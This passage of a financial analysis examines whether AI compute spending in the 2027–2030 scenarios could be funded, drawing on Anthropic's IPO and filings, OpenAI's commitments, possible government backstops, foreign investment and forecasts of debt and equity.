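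Sales seem to have picked up since then. MarketBeat's automated stock alert, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, cites a GF Securities analyst who put the run rate at $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic has not confirmed that figure.

### Why Anthropic reported a $104 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, three times its revenue. About $94.3 billion of the loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments.

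Suppose an investor lends a lab $1 billion and may exchange the loan for 1% of the company. When the company is worth $100 billion, that right is worth $1 billion. If the company's value rises to $1 trillion, the right is worth $10 billion. Accounting rules treat the convertible loan as a debt, so the lab has to report a $9 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a little less of the company.

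This happened to Anthropic on a huge scale. Amazon's notes alone were worth $108.6 billion at the end of June, according to Grandhi. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests treating the notes as if their holders had already converted them. That is sensible for a financing test, because conversion costs shareholders but does not reduce the cash available for computing.

Anthropic's operating loss is a better guide to its business. It was $693 million in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express, and about $1.2 billion over nine months. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that operations still brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half, and that capex was only $482 million. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June and still held $131.7 billion of it. Capex will probably rise, because Anthropic has started to buy some of its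 own chips instead of renting them.

### What the share sale raised

Anthropic went public on 19 November, in the middle of the sell-off in AI shares and debt. It sold shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for an IPO, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders sold a small part of the shares, so about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

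Anthropic's prospectus also included a private sale of $26 billion of shares to business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Some of that money will return to these partners as rent or payment for chips.

The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. They later fell below $83, then recovered to about $120 by early December. In early October, before the sale, prospective buyers had thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

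The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so new investors got roughly 7% of the company for $105 billion. At half that valuation, Anthropic would have had to sell about 14% to raise the same amount. Stock markets can therefore provide a lab with as much money as a hyperscaler spends on capex in a year, at least when the lab's revenue is growing as fast as Anthropic's. One successful sale is weak evidence that a lab could raise that much every year.

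### Long contracts and customers who can leave

Some of Anthropic's largest contracts bind it much more firmly than others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the terms of the Amazon and SpaceX deals. A Wall Street Journal report on a draft of the prospectus, quoted by thezvi, covers the deals with Google, Microsoft and two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda.

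| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Must Anthropic pay for capacity it does not use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | can cancel from 2027 |
| Google | $111 billion | 2033 | yes |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | yes |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion | 2033 and 2034 | – |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | – | yes |

The SpaceX contract is the most flexible. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that Anthropic can end it from 2027 with 90 days' notice. SpaceX will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. If Anthropic gave notice on January 1, 2027, it would save up to $19 billion by the end of September. It would also lose the computing power, so it would do this only if it had too few customers or found a cheaper supplier.

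Other contracts cost less if the supplier delivers less than planned. But Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of it.

Published totals for Anthropic's obligations range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. The $518 billion figure comes from a Reuters report on a confidential early draft of the prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The $900.9 billion figure includes leases that run as late as 2045 but excludes agreements without fixed dollar amounts, which Mint puts at another $150 billion to $175 billion. For a scenario that ends in 2030, the relevant figure is the $451 billion.

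Anthropic's backlog of signed customer orders was $13.8 billion in September, equal to about ten weeks of revenue and a fifth of the contract payments it owes over the next year. Usage-based fees make up 79% of revenue. If customers cut their usage by 30%, revenue would fall by about $16 billion a year, but most of Anthropic's payments to cloud companies would stay the same.

Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, according to Grandhi, so Anthropic could lose a lot of business within months if one release disappoints.

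So far, customers have chosen to buy more. A typical group of Anthropic's business customers spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as it had a year earlier. Kahn reports that Anthropic is also offering lower prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts make revenue safer but reduce the profit on each sale.

### OpenAI, from unaudited figures

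OpenAI is still private, so the same test has to rely on press leaks, executives' statements and investor presentations. The quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited too, but the company is legally liable for them.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a republished Wall Street Journal report, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. People familiar with the matter said this was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target, and they blamed the weak reception of its GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so its figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $68 billion.

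Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that the figure was close to $70 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has since said it was close to $50 billion at the end of that month. According to The Paypers, OpenAI had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of 2026.

By late 2025, OpenAI had announced contracts worth about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. The Journal now puts OpenAI's computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade.

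| | Anthropic | OpenAI (unaudited) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments through 2030 | $451 billion | about $750 billion |
| Annualized revenue | $68 billion | $50 billion |
| Commitments divided by revenue | 6.6 | 15 |
| Money on hand, end of September | $132 billion | over $130 billion |
| Latest share sale | $105 billion, at about $1.5 trillion | size undisclosed, at $1.25 trillion |

OpenAI has not published the amount due in the next twelve months, but its 2026 compute bill of about $50 billion allows a rough estimate. If the bill grew by the same percentage every year and totaled $750 billion from 2027 to 2030, it would be about $80 billion in 2027, $129 billion in 2028 and over $300 billion in 2030. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and other costs took the same share of revenue as at Anthropic, OpenAI would need about $52 billion beyond its revenue in 2027 and $101 billion in 2028, and it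 would run out of money in the autumn of 2028.

OpenAI therefore passes the test for the next year, but it will need new investors or much faster growth at least a year before Anthropic would. Both may be harder to get than they were in the summer. OpenAI recently cut the size of its latest funding round, lowered its target valuation, and postponed its stock-market listing, probably to 2027. It is also counting on new income, such as ChatGPT advertising, which launched this year and already brings in $3 billion a year at the present rate.

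A well-known HSBC estimate from November 2025 is now out of date. The bank calculated that OpenAI would spend about $792 billion on renting computing power by 2030 and would be $207 billion short, even with strong revenue growth. The expected spending has hardly changed, but OpenAI has since raised a great deal of money, and its annualized revenue has more than doubled from about $20 billion. Its cash now equals over 60% of the shortfall HSBC calculated, although it can't simply be subtracted from that figure because HSBC had already counted some of OpenAI's cash and credit. The estimate is still a useful warning that a lab can grow very quickly and need outside money for years.

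### How this compares with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* needs only one company to be this large. Dean projects that the leading company's compute bill will rise from $40 billion in 2026, which is less than OpenAI's actual bill, to $100 billion in 2027. Anthropic's contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. Dean's figures, spread evenly within each year, give about $85 billion for the same months.

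The scenario's revenue projection drew on an estimate by the forecasting firm FutureSearch that the leading company would reach roughly $100 billion a year by mid-2027. Anthropic would need to grow 14% a quarter from its third-quarter run rate to reach that level, less than a third of its latest pace. OpenAI would have to double its revenue in about seven months after two months of almost no growth.

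Revenue of $100 billion would barely cover a $100 billion compute bill, so the leading company would still need investors to pay for its staff and other costs. At Anthropic's present ratio of compute costs to sales, a company with a $100 billion compute bill would have about $172 billion of revenue. Anthropic could cover the difference from the cash it already has, so a lack of money is unlikely to stop a company like the scenario's OpenBrain before the end of 2027.

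Dean argues that the scenario's revenue path is plausible given its rapid AI progress. But in 2025, actual revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario while capabilities were behind it. Labs can apparently earn this much with weaker systems than Dean assumed, which makes the spending more believable but makes revenue a poor sign that the scenario's AI systems will arrive on time. His argument is stronger for the years after 2027, because Anthropic would need to triple its revenue to pay for the contracts it has already signed, and it would probably need better models to do that.

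## Government money as a backstop

A government might pay for the next round of data centres if customers, lenders and shareholders will not. The United States could borrow enough to fund the whole AI build-out, but its famous crash programmes, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, cost far less. So far, the US government has helped AI companies mostly through tax breaks, small investments and lighter rules.

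### The national-security argument

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects AI to earn enough to justify the investment. He adds that, "if nothing else", AI's importance to national security could lead the government to pool the country's resources in a project of its own. In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that around 2026 or 2027 officials will start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for human-level AI, and that the national-security agencies will become heavily involved.

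In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project its top recommendation, according to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025).

*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts his premises about computing power and military importance as believable but argues that a state takeover need not follow. A government that wants powerful AI could also buy it from the labs, regulate them or guarantee their loans. Taking over the labs and their existing computers would give the government more computing power but add no money, so a takeover would be a backstop only if the government also paid for new chips.

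### Checking the historical comparisons

Aschenbrenner writes that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each reached 0.4% of GDP in their peak year, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives the same figure. In total, they cost about $22 billion and $98 billion respectively in 2008 dollars. Even in today's dollars, their combined cost is less than Amazon plans to spend on capex in 2026.

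Berg and Ho use 0.8% of GDP for Apollo, but they count everything NASA spent. The Congressional Research Service puts NASA's 1966 budget at $4.5 billion, of which Apollo received $3 billion. If Apollo was 0.4% of GDP, the whole agency was about 0.6%, so 0.8% looks high even for all of NASA.

Aschenbrenner's other comparison is with the Second World War, during which, he says, the US borrowed over 60% of GDP. That is consistent with the rise in public debt from a little over 40% of GDP in 1941 to about 106% in 1946. Because the borrowing built up over several years, the table spreads it over four years to make it comparable with yearly capex. The table uses Berg and Ho's figure for 2025 GDP.

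| Programme | Share of GDP | Yearly amount today | Compared with the four companies' 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan or Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion | one sixth |
| All of NASA, peak year | 0.6–0.8% | $183–244 billion | a quarter to a third |
| US borrowing in the Second World War | about 15% | $4.6 trillion | six times |

Borrowing on a wartime scale would cover the $2 trillion that Aschenbrenner expects the world to spend on AI in 2028, but not the $8 trillion he expects for 2030. The US has kept up such borrowing for several years only during a world war. It came close for one year in 2020, when the pandemic pushed the deficit to about 15% of GDP. In both cases the money paid for a national emergency, and no single technology received much of it. The Manhattan Project, for example, took 1% of federal spending in its peak year.

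The comparison with Apollo has another weakness. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government was the customer for both the atomic bomb and the moon landing, so neither had to make a profit. Federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, however, had to produce results that private companies wanted. One such programme, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, backed large projects that industry thought too risky. It closed in 1986, after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration stopped supporting it. Most AI data centres also need private customers, so a federal AI programme could fail in the same way if AI became much cheaper to run or the White House changed hands.

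### How large a model the government could pay for

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a national project could train a model using about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That would be 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 used, and about 500 times as much as the largest model at the time.

They reach this number in two ways. The first starts with a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% spent on computing hardware. They assume that computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year and that the chips work on one training run for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed. The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

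In the second method, which has no separate budget, Berg and Ho add up the Nvidia chips that US companies already own or are likely to buy. They use a figure of about $230 billion of hardware a year, or 27 million H100-equivalents. Using all of these chips for one 100-day run would give about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The estimate assumes that private investment continues, so it doesn't show what the government could do if investors stopped paying. Berg and Ho think that just putting the country's AI chips under one organisation would bring larger models forward by about a year.

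The first method is therefore the relevant one for a backstop. Its three-year budget of $732 billion is about what the four largest cloud companies will spend in 2026 alone, so the government could not replace their spending, but it would not need to in order to keep the largest training run going. Even half the budget, $122 billion a year, which matches the Apollo peak, would pay for a run nearly 3,000 times the size of GPT-4's, provided the government bought chips for little else. The backstop would not cover businesses that rent computing power for ordinary products.

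Berg and Ho are probably too confident about electricity. They calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants planned for 2027. They appear to scale the chips' power use down to 40%, as they do for speed, but chips can draw nearly full power while computing well below their theoretical speed. At full power the cluster would need about 18 gigawatts.

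They also assume ample money and political support, and mention that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Labs would also need time for test runs, since they can't safely make a model hundreds of times larger in one step. Nobody has started such a project, so the 2027 date is out of reach. If the government began in 2027, the same three-year plan would end in late 2029.

### What the US government already provides

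Federal support takes many forms, and only some of them give a company cash.

| Form of support | Example | Authority | Does it provide cash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster tax deductions | about $17 billion less tax in the first year on $100 billion of servers | tax law of July 2025 | yes, but later taxes are higher |
| Shares in companies | $8.9 billion for about 10% of Intel | deals by the administration, using money meant for chip programmes | yes |
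| Loans | $1 billion to restart a reactor that will supply Microsoft | Energy Department loan programme | yes, to the power company |
| Purchase contracts | up to $200 million each for four AI labs | defence budget | yes, in return for services |
| Priority for orders | a place at the front of the queue for turbines or chips | Defense Production Act of 1950 | not by itself |
| Land | a former uranium plant in Ohio | Energy Department lease | no |

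The tax deductions are probably worth the most. A company that deducts the cost of $100 billion of servers immediately, instead of over five years, pays $16.8 billion less tax in the first year at the 21% federal rate. The cloud companies' operating cash flow already includes this saving, so listing it as a separate source of funds in a scenario test would count it twice.

The government now owns shares in 41 companies, but it had committed only about $10 billion to such deals by February, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Most of that was $8.9 billion for Intel, much of which was not new money. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion came from chip grants that Intel had already won but not received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme called Secure Enclave. The administration made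 these investments without asking Congress. That is quick, but it limits the administration to money Congress has already approved for something else.

The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a supplier's other customers. Berg and Ho count over 100 uses of it during the COVID pandemic. The act would help a project that had money but couldn't get turbines. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, the conservative columnist Horowitz cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials discussed using the act to pressure Nvidia's board.

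Federal land is useful for the same reason. The Energy Department is leasing the Ohio site to SB Energy, which is building the campus where Nvidia has guaranteed OpenAI's rent, according to Banyan Hill's *Who’s Going to Pay for the AI Boom?* The same investment newsletter reports that partners in the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science, have committed more than $800 million in computing, models and other support. The partners are giving this support to the programme, so it isn't evidence of federal funding for data centres.

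Some proposals would move money or ownership from the companies to the government. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). The stake would be worth about $62 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation, but OpenAI would receive nothing for it. Blaze Media's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that public ownership would give politicians a reason to rescue the company later. If so, the gift would make a rescue more likely, although no law would require one.

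### Is lighter regulation a bailout?

In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which give companies cash or credit guarantees, and covert ones, which help them through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They class as covert a Senate-approved permitting bill that would write many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law. They also object that in the summer the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, in effect exempted some data-centre debt from important requirements.

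AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* uses "bailout" even more broadly and says it has already started, counting direct investments, tax subsidies, government purchases of AI and help with foreign sales. Such measures do favour the industry, but most of them should not be listed as separate funding sources. Easier rules for selling data-centre debt may persuade investors to buy more of it, but that money would be counted as private lending. Faster permits would affect a scenario mainly by shortening construction times.

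### Money from the Gulf, Japan and China

The largest foreign pledges are much bigger than anything the US government has offered. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years, and Japan pledged $550 billion, much of it as loans and guarantees from state lenders. MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi, was among the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. But both pledges cover many industries besides AI, so a test should count only deals that have closed. Even the Emirates' full pledge would come to $140 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four cloud companies are spending.

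Gulf governments would also like some of the data centres in their own countries. Aschenbrenner opposes this because a foreign government could seize the buildings or steal the models. WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* reports that on 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build abroad, that he had not told his staff of the plan, and that nobody knew how he would enforce it. Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the threat did not reverse American support for data centres in the Emirates because the president was talking about American companies, but that distinction is hard to apply when the tenant of a Gulf data centre is American.

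China's government supports its industry more directly, but the sums are small next to American capex. Its third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised AI companies and their suppliers one trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over five years. That averages about $28 billion a year, while Alphabet alone spent $51 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026. These totals understate the support because they leave out local governments and other state banks. Chinese funding is also steadier in a downturn, because state lenders can keep lending when a private bank would stop.

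### The 2025 dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could provide a backstop for AI financing. She said a guarantee would lower borrowing costs and let companies borrow more against each chip. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on a one-gigawatt data centre from 11%, as on Volta's loan, to Microsoft's 5.5%, the owner would save about $1.4 billion a year.

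The reaction was hostile, and Friar said the same day that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the US had at least five major companies building frontier models, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman said OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres.

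The remark did have some basis. Blaze Media notes that OpenAI had asked the White House science office in a letter for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to build up the AI industry. Altman explained that the company had discussed guarantees for American chip factories, which are different from a guarantee for OpenAI's own debts.

Sacks's argument is persuasive when one lab fails and its rivals are healthy, but it does not cover the case that matters most to a scenario, in which investors turn away from all the labs at once. In 2025 he did not have to say what the government would do in that case.

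### What officials have said since the sell-off

The administration has mostly denied that there is a problem. On 22 October Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks (Ruberry (2026), *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). A month later he blamed the falling market partly on the Federal Reserve and partly on Democrats' election gains, which he said made investors fear a slower build-out (CBS News' *Transcript* (2026)). He described demand for Nvidia's chips as nearly unlimited.

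Trump has shown more interest in taking stakes in AI companies than in lending to them. Sen reports in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* that in October Trump said he might consider deals with OpenAI and Anthropic like the one with Intel, but ruled out nationalising the leading labs. After Nvidia's board brought Jensen Huang back as chief executive on 23 November, Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia. Nvidia doesn't need the money, and if the government bought existing shares, its payment would go to the selling shareholders rather than towards data centres.

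The president still supports individual companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that he personally lobbied Nvidia's directors to reinstate Huang. Huang denies that Trump pressured the board but acknowledges that the administration gave it assurances. Lenders may reasonably conclude that this White House would try to help Nvidia in a crisis, but they have less reason to expect it to help a neocloud.

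In Congress, opposition to a rescue comes from the left and from some conservatives. Two senior House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, drafted a resolution in October that would have Congress refuse any extra money or exceptional regulatory help to companies facing collapse because of AI (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*). They had not introduced it when the text became public, and even if passed, it might not bind Congress. Horowitz argues from the right that national security should not become a "blank check" for companies that borrowed too much. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November and take control in January, so the White House will then need their votes for any new money.

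### How quickly the money could come

Congress can act quickly in a crisis. In October 2008, less than three weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, it approved $700 billion to rescue the banks, an amount close to the four cloud companies' capex for 2026. But the money was used mainly to keep existing banks from collapsing. A similar rescue in 2027 might repay an AI company's lenders without funding any new data centres, in which case a scenario's dates would slip even though the government had spent hundreds of billions.

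Building something new takes longer. Congress agreed to fund Apollo in 1961, but spending didn't peak until 1966. The Manhattan Project was quicker, with a successful test three and a half years after Roosevelt's tentative approval. But it had wartime powers and so little oversight that congressional leaders approved its money without knowing what it was for. It cost $2.2 billion, against an original estimate of $148 million.

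Loan guarantees would be the quickest way to stretch a small budget. Under a 1990 law, Congress has to set aside only the loss that officials expect on a guarantee, not the full loan. If the expected loss were 18%, as for the risky lab whose debt a chipmaker would gladly guarantee, $18 billion from Congress could support $100 billion of loans. The low upfront cost appeals to politicians but is dangerous, because AI borrowers would probably default in the same slump, and the government could then lose several times what it had set aside.

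The federal deficit makes a large programme harder but not impossible. A year of spending at Apollo's peak share of GDP would add $122 billion, or about 7%, to the 2025 deficit of roughly $1.8 trillion. Interest on that amount would be about $6 billion a year at 5%. Yields on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% in September for the first time since 2007, according to the Greek business site Newmoney. Paying for all of the four companies' capex would raise the deficit by about 40%, at a time when investors already want higher interest to hold government debt.

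Voters may be a bigger obstacle than the deficit. About three-quarters of respondents to the AP Voter Poll opposed a new data centre in their community, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. People who oppose a local data centre may not oppose federal loans, but a politician who votes for the loans would be funding buildings that most voters do not want nearby. The technology companies seem to have noticed, as WFTV reports that they are now promising to take fewer taxpayer handouts.

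Local opposition could also stop fully funded projects. New York has a one-year moratorium on new data centres, 16 more states are considering bans, and at least 100 towns and cities have already passed their own, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Ukrainian site LB.ua. Federal money can't secure a building permit in those places. The permitting bill before the House would help some energy projects, and Trump has suggested that towns bargain for tax breaks, cheaper electricity or direct payments. These concessions would slightly raise the cost of each data centre, and companies would have to pay before they could start building.

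## Adding up the sources of money for 2027, 2028 and 2030

*AI 2027* requires $1 trillion of capital spending in 2027, and Aschenbrenner's scenario requires $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. On middling assumptions, the combined money available from companies, investors, lenders, suppliers and governments easily covers the 2027 spending but falls about 13% short in 2028. In 2030 it falls far short even on generous assumptions.

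### What forecasters expect companies to spend

The cloud companies have said that capex will rise again in 2027 but have given no figures. Analysts' average estimates for 2027 are $322 billion for Alphabet, $299 billion for Amazon, $212 billion for Meta, $205 billion for Microsoft and $91 billion for Oracle, according to a report by the rating agency Fitch summarised in Aktiencheck's *KI-Anleihen* (2026). Fitch's own forecast is lower.

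Other forecasts come from ICICI Bank (NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out*), Bank of America (LaC News24), Goldman Sachs (Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027*), Morgan Stanley (张's *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元*) and JPMorgan (Mint's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*).

| $ billion | Covers | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
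| Analysts' consensus | five hyperscalers | 1,129 | – | – |
| ICICI Bank | five hyperscalers | 1,069 | 1,184 | 1,213 |
| Bank of America | five hyperscalers | up to 1,163 | – | – |
| Goldman Sachs | hyperscalers | 1,200 | 1,400 | – |
| Morgan Stanley | hyperscalers and neoclouds, with leases | 1,580 | 1,810 | – |
| JPMorgan | all AI-related capex | 1,400 | about the same | – |
| The two scenarios | world AI spending | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

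The $1 trillion in *AI 2027* now looks low for 2027. The research firm Entext, among the most cautious forecasters, expects growth of only about 25%, but even that would raise Goldman Sachs's estimate of the worldwide total from $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.25 trillion in 2027.

Aschenbrenner's projection diverges from the forecasters' in 2028. He expects spending to double that year, while Goldman Sachs expects growth of 12%, Morgan Stanley 14% and JPMorgan almost none. Forecasters have been too low before. August's consensus for 2026 was 47% higher than January's, and if Morgan Stanley's 2028 figure is too low by the same proportion, spending that year would be $2.7 trillion, well above Aschenbrenner's figure. But his 2030 figure is more than six times ICICI's, and buyers outside the five hyperscalers cannot account for a gap that large.

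### What each source could supply

Company cash is the largest source. In October, Bank of America expected the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow to fall $163 billion short of capex in 2027 (also reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI, conto salato per le big tech*, 2026). With capex of $1,163 billion, that implies operating cash flow of about $1 trillion. ICICI expects capex to equal 104% of operating cash flow, which implies nearly the same amount. But the five companies now generate only about $700 billion a year in operating cash flow, including a small allowance for Oracle. Moody's found a similar level, $644 billion after dividends, for the five and CoreWeave in the year to June (Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*).

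Both forecasts therefore assume that cash flow will grow by more than 40%. If it grew by 20%, the shortfall in Bank of America's forecast would be about $320 billion. The bank has instead lowered its estimate to $131 billion, according to 金融界's *美银预测超大规模云厂商2027年自由现金流约负1310亿美元* (2026).

In the low case below, operating cash flow grows by 10% a year from $700 billion, and in the middle case by 20%. The high case starts from $1 trillion in 2027 and grows by 30% a year. All three subtract $155 billion a year for ordinary capex and an assumed $50 billion for dividends. They leave out the cash of other buyers, such as Chinese cloud companies, so they are slightly too low.

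For new shares, the low case counts only the $25 billion that Meta will receive from its forward sale. The middle case adds $50 billion a year, the pace at which Alphabet sold shares in the third quarter, and the high case adds Meta's planned $60 billion of Class C shares. Wallstreetcn's *高盛警告* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs credit trader Jeffrey Papai expects hyperscalers to sell fewer shares in 2027, so the high case may be too high.

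Forecasts of investment-grade debt differ mainly in what they count. Fitch gets about $280 billion for the five hyperscalers by assuming that they borrow 25% of their capex. Goldman Sachs assumes 35% and gets about $400 billion, excluding leases and debt that partners raise off the companies' balance sheets (中财网's *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026)). JPMorgan expects $450 billion from AI-focused companies worldwide, up from $368 billion in 2026, but calls the estimate "highly tentative", according to a second Aktiencheck article. These three figures are the low, middle and high cases. Almost all of this would be new borrowing rather than refinancing, because Papai finds that only about $45 billion of hyperscalers' and chipmakers' debt falls due in 2027 and 2028.

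Riskier debt is harder to count because much of it is private. JPMorgan expects $65 billion of high-yield bonds and leveraged loans in 2027 and $25 billion to $35 billion of securities backed by assets such as data-centre rents. The low case includes $90 billion from these markets and nothing from private lenders. The middle case adds project finance, which Bank of America says has raised $215 billion for data centres since August 2025, or about $165 billion a year. The high case adds $100 billion of structured chip financing, a market that Papai thinks could be larger. Some of this debt may also appear in JPMorgan's $450 billion, so the high case probably counts a little of it twice.

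Supplier money is small because the table leaves out guarantees. The high case is the $50 billion that UBS thought a pullback by Nvidia could remove, the middle case is half of that, and the low case is zero. For public money, the middle case is the roughly $30 billion a year that the Bank of China promised AI companies and their suppliers. From 2028, the high case adds US spending at the share of GDP that Apollo reached at its peak, since Congress could hardly act sooner.

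After 2027, the money from shares, both kinds of debt and suppliers stays flat in the low case, and grows by 20% a year in the middle case and 50% a year in the high case.

### The table of needs and sources

Each cell gives the low, middle and high cases in billions of dollars.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company cash | 565 / 635 / 795 | 640 / 800 / 1,095 | 820 / 1,245 / 1,990 |
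| New shares | 25 / 75 / 135 | 25 / 90 / 200 | 25 / 130 / 455 |
| Investment-grade debt | 280 / 400 / 450 | 280 / 480 / 675 | 280 / 690 / 1,520 |
| Riskier debt | 90 / 260 / 360 | 90 / 310 / 540 | 90 / 450 / 1,215 |
| Supplier money | 0 / 25 / 50 | 0 / 30 / 75 | 0 / 45 / 170 |
| Public money | 0 / 30 / 30 | 0 / 30 / 150 | 0 / 30 / 150 |
| Total sources | 960 / 1,425 / 1,820 | 1,035 / 1,740 / 2,735 | 1,215 / 2,590 / 5,500 |
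| Scenario's need | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Surplus or shortfall | −40 / +425 / +820 | −965 / −260 / +735 | −6,785 / −5,410 / −2,500 |
| Which source fails first | riskier debt | investment-grade debt | company cash |
| Need as a share of world output | 0.8% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Need as a share of world investment | 3% | 6% | 22% |

The middle total for 2027 is close to the $1.4 trillion that JPMorgan expects companies to spend, and it just covers the $1.4 trillion that Dean's chip numbers seem to require if buildings cost what they do now. The 2027 spending in *AI 2027* can therefore be financed on either figure, unless lenders and shareholders become much more cautious.

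The debt figures are mostly forecasts of what companies will choose to borrow, so lenders might supply more if asked, and probably would for the strongest companies.

### Which source runs out first

Riskier debt is the weak point in 2027 because its borrowers have the least room to take on more interest. Morgan Stanley puts interest cover, the number of times a company's earnings would pay its interest, at about 31 for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. It would fall to about 12 if they issued another $400 billion of bonds. For Oracle and SpaceX it is only about 4, and $120 billion of new bonds would cut it to 1.8. The bank's strategists expect the first four companies to keep to their plans, while companies with lower ratings may have to limit their spending, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026).

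In Aschenbrenner's scenario, spending rises by $1 trillion in 2028, but company cash in the middle case rises by only $165 billion. Most of the rest would have to come from bondholders. If investment-grade bonds filled the whole $260 billion gap, companies would have to sell $740 billion of them, about a fifth of all such bonds sold worldwide in a year. JPMorgan already sees debt markets approaching their limits at the 2027 level.

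The money for 2028 also has to be raised early. JPMorgan's strategists say "funding in 2027 is really for 2028", because projects take years to build and raise their capital at the start. For spending to reach $2 trillion in 2028, borrowing in 2027 would probably have to be much higher than any forecast above.

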